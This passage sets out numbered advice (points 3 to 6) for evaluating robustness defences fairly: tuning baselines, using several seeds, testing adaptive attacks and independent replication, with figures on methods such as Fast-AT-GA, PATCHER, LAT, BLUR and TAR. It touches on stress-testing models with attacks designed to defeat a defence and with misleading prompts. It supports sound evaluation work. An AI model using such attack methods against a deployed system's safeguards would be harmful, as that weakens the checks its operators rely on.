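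3. Tune the baselines as carefully as the new method. Zhang and colleagues used one penalty strength for Fast-AT-GA on three networks, although its developers had recommended that value for the smallest. At 16/255, its clean accuracy on the two larger networks was below 46%, while Fast-BAT's was above 68%. Small details can matter as well. An earlier paper had reported that two-step PGD training was prone to catastrophic overfitting, but Zhang and colleagues found it much more stable when the attack began from a random point.

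4. Repeat each experiment with several random seeds. On one of the larger networks, the standard deviation of Fast-AT-GA's clean accuracy was almost 14 points, so a single run could have made the method look good or useless. For attacks, researchers should also report the most successful run, because an attacker can keep trying.

5. Include attacks that training did not simulate, and at least one that someone designed to defeat the defence. A close rival matters here too. The most effective misleading prompts worked 53.5% of the time against PATCHER, but only slightly more often, at 55.0%, against LAT, a method that trains a model to withstand changes to its internal activations.

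6. Have an independent team repeat the experiment with the released code and weights. Developers know how to get the best from their own method and may not look as hard for its weaknesses. The re-runs of BLUR and TAR changed the assessment of both methods.
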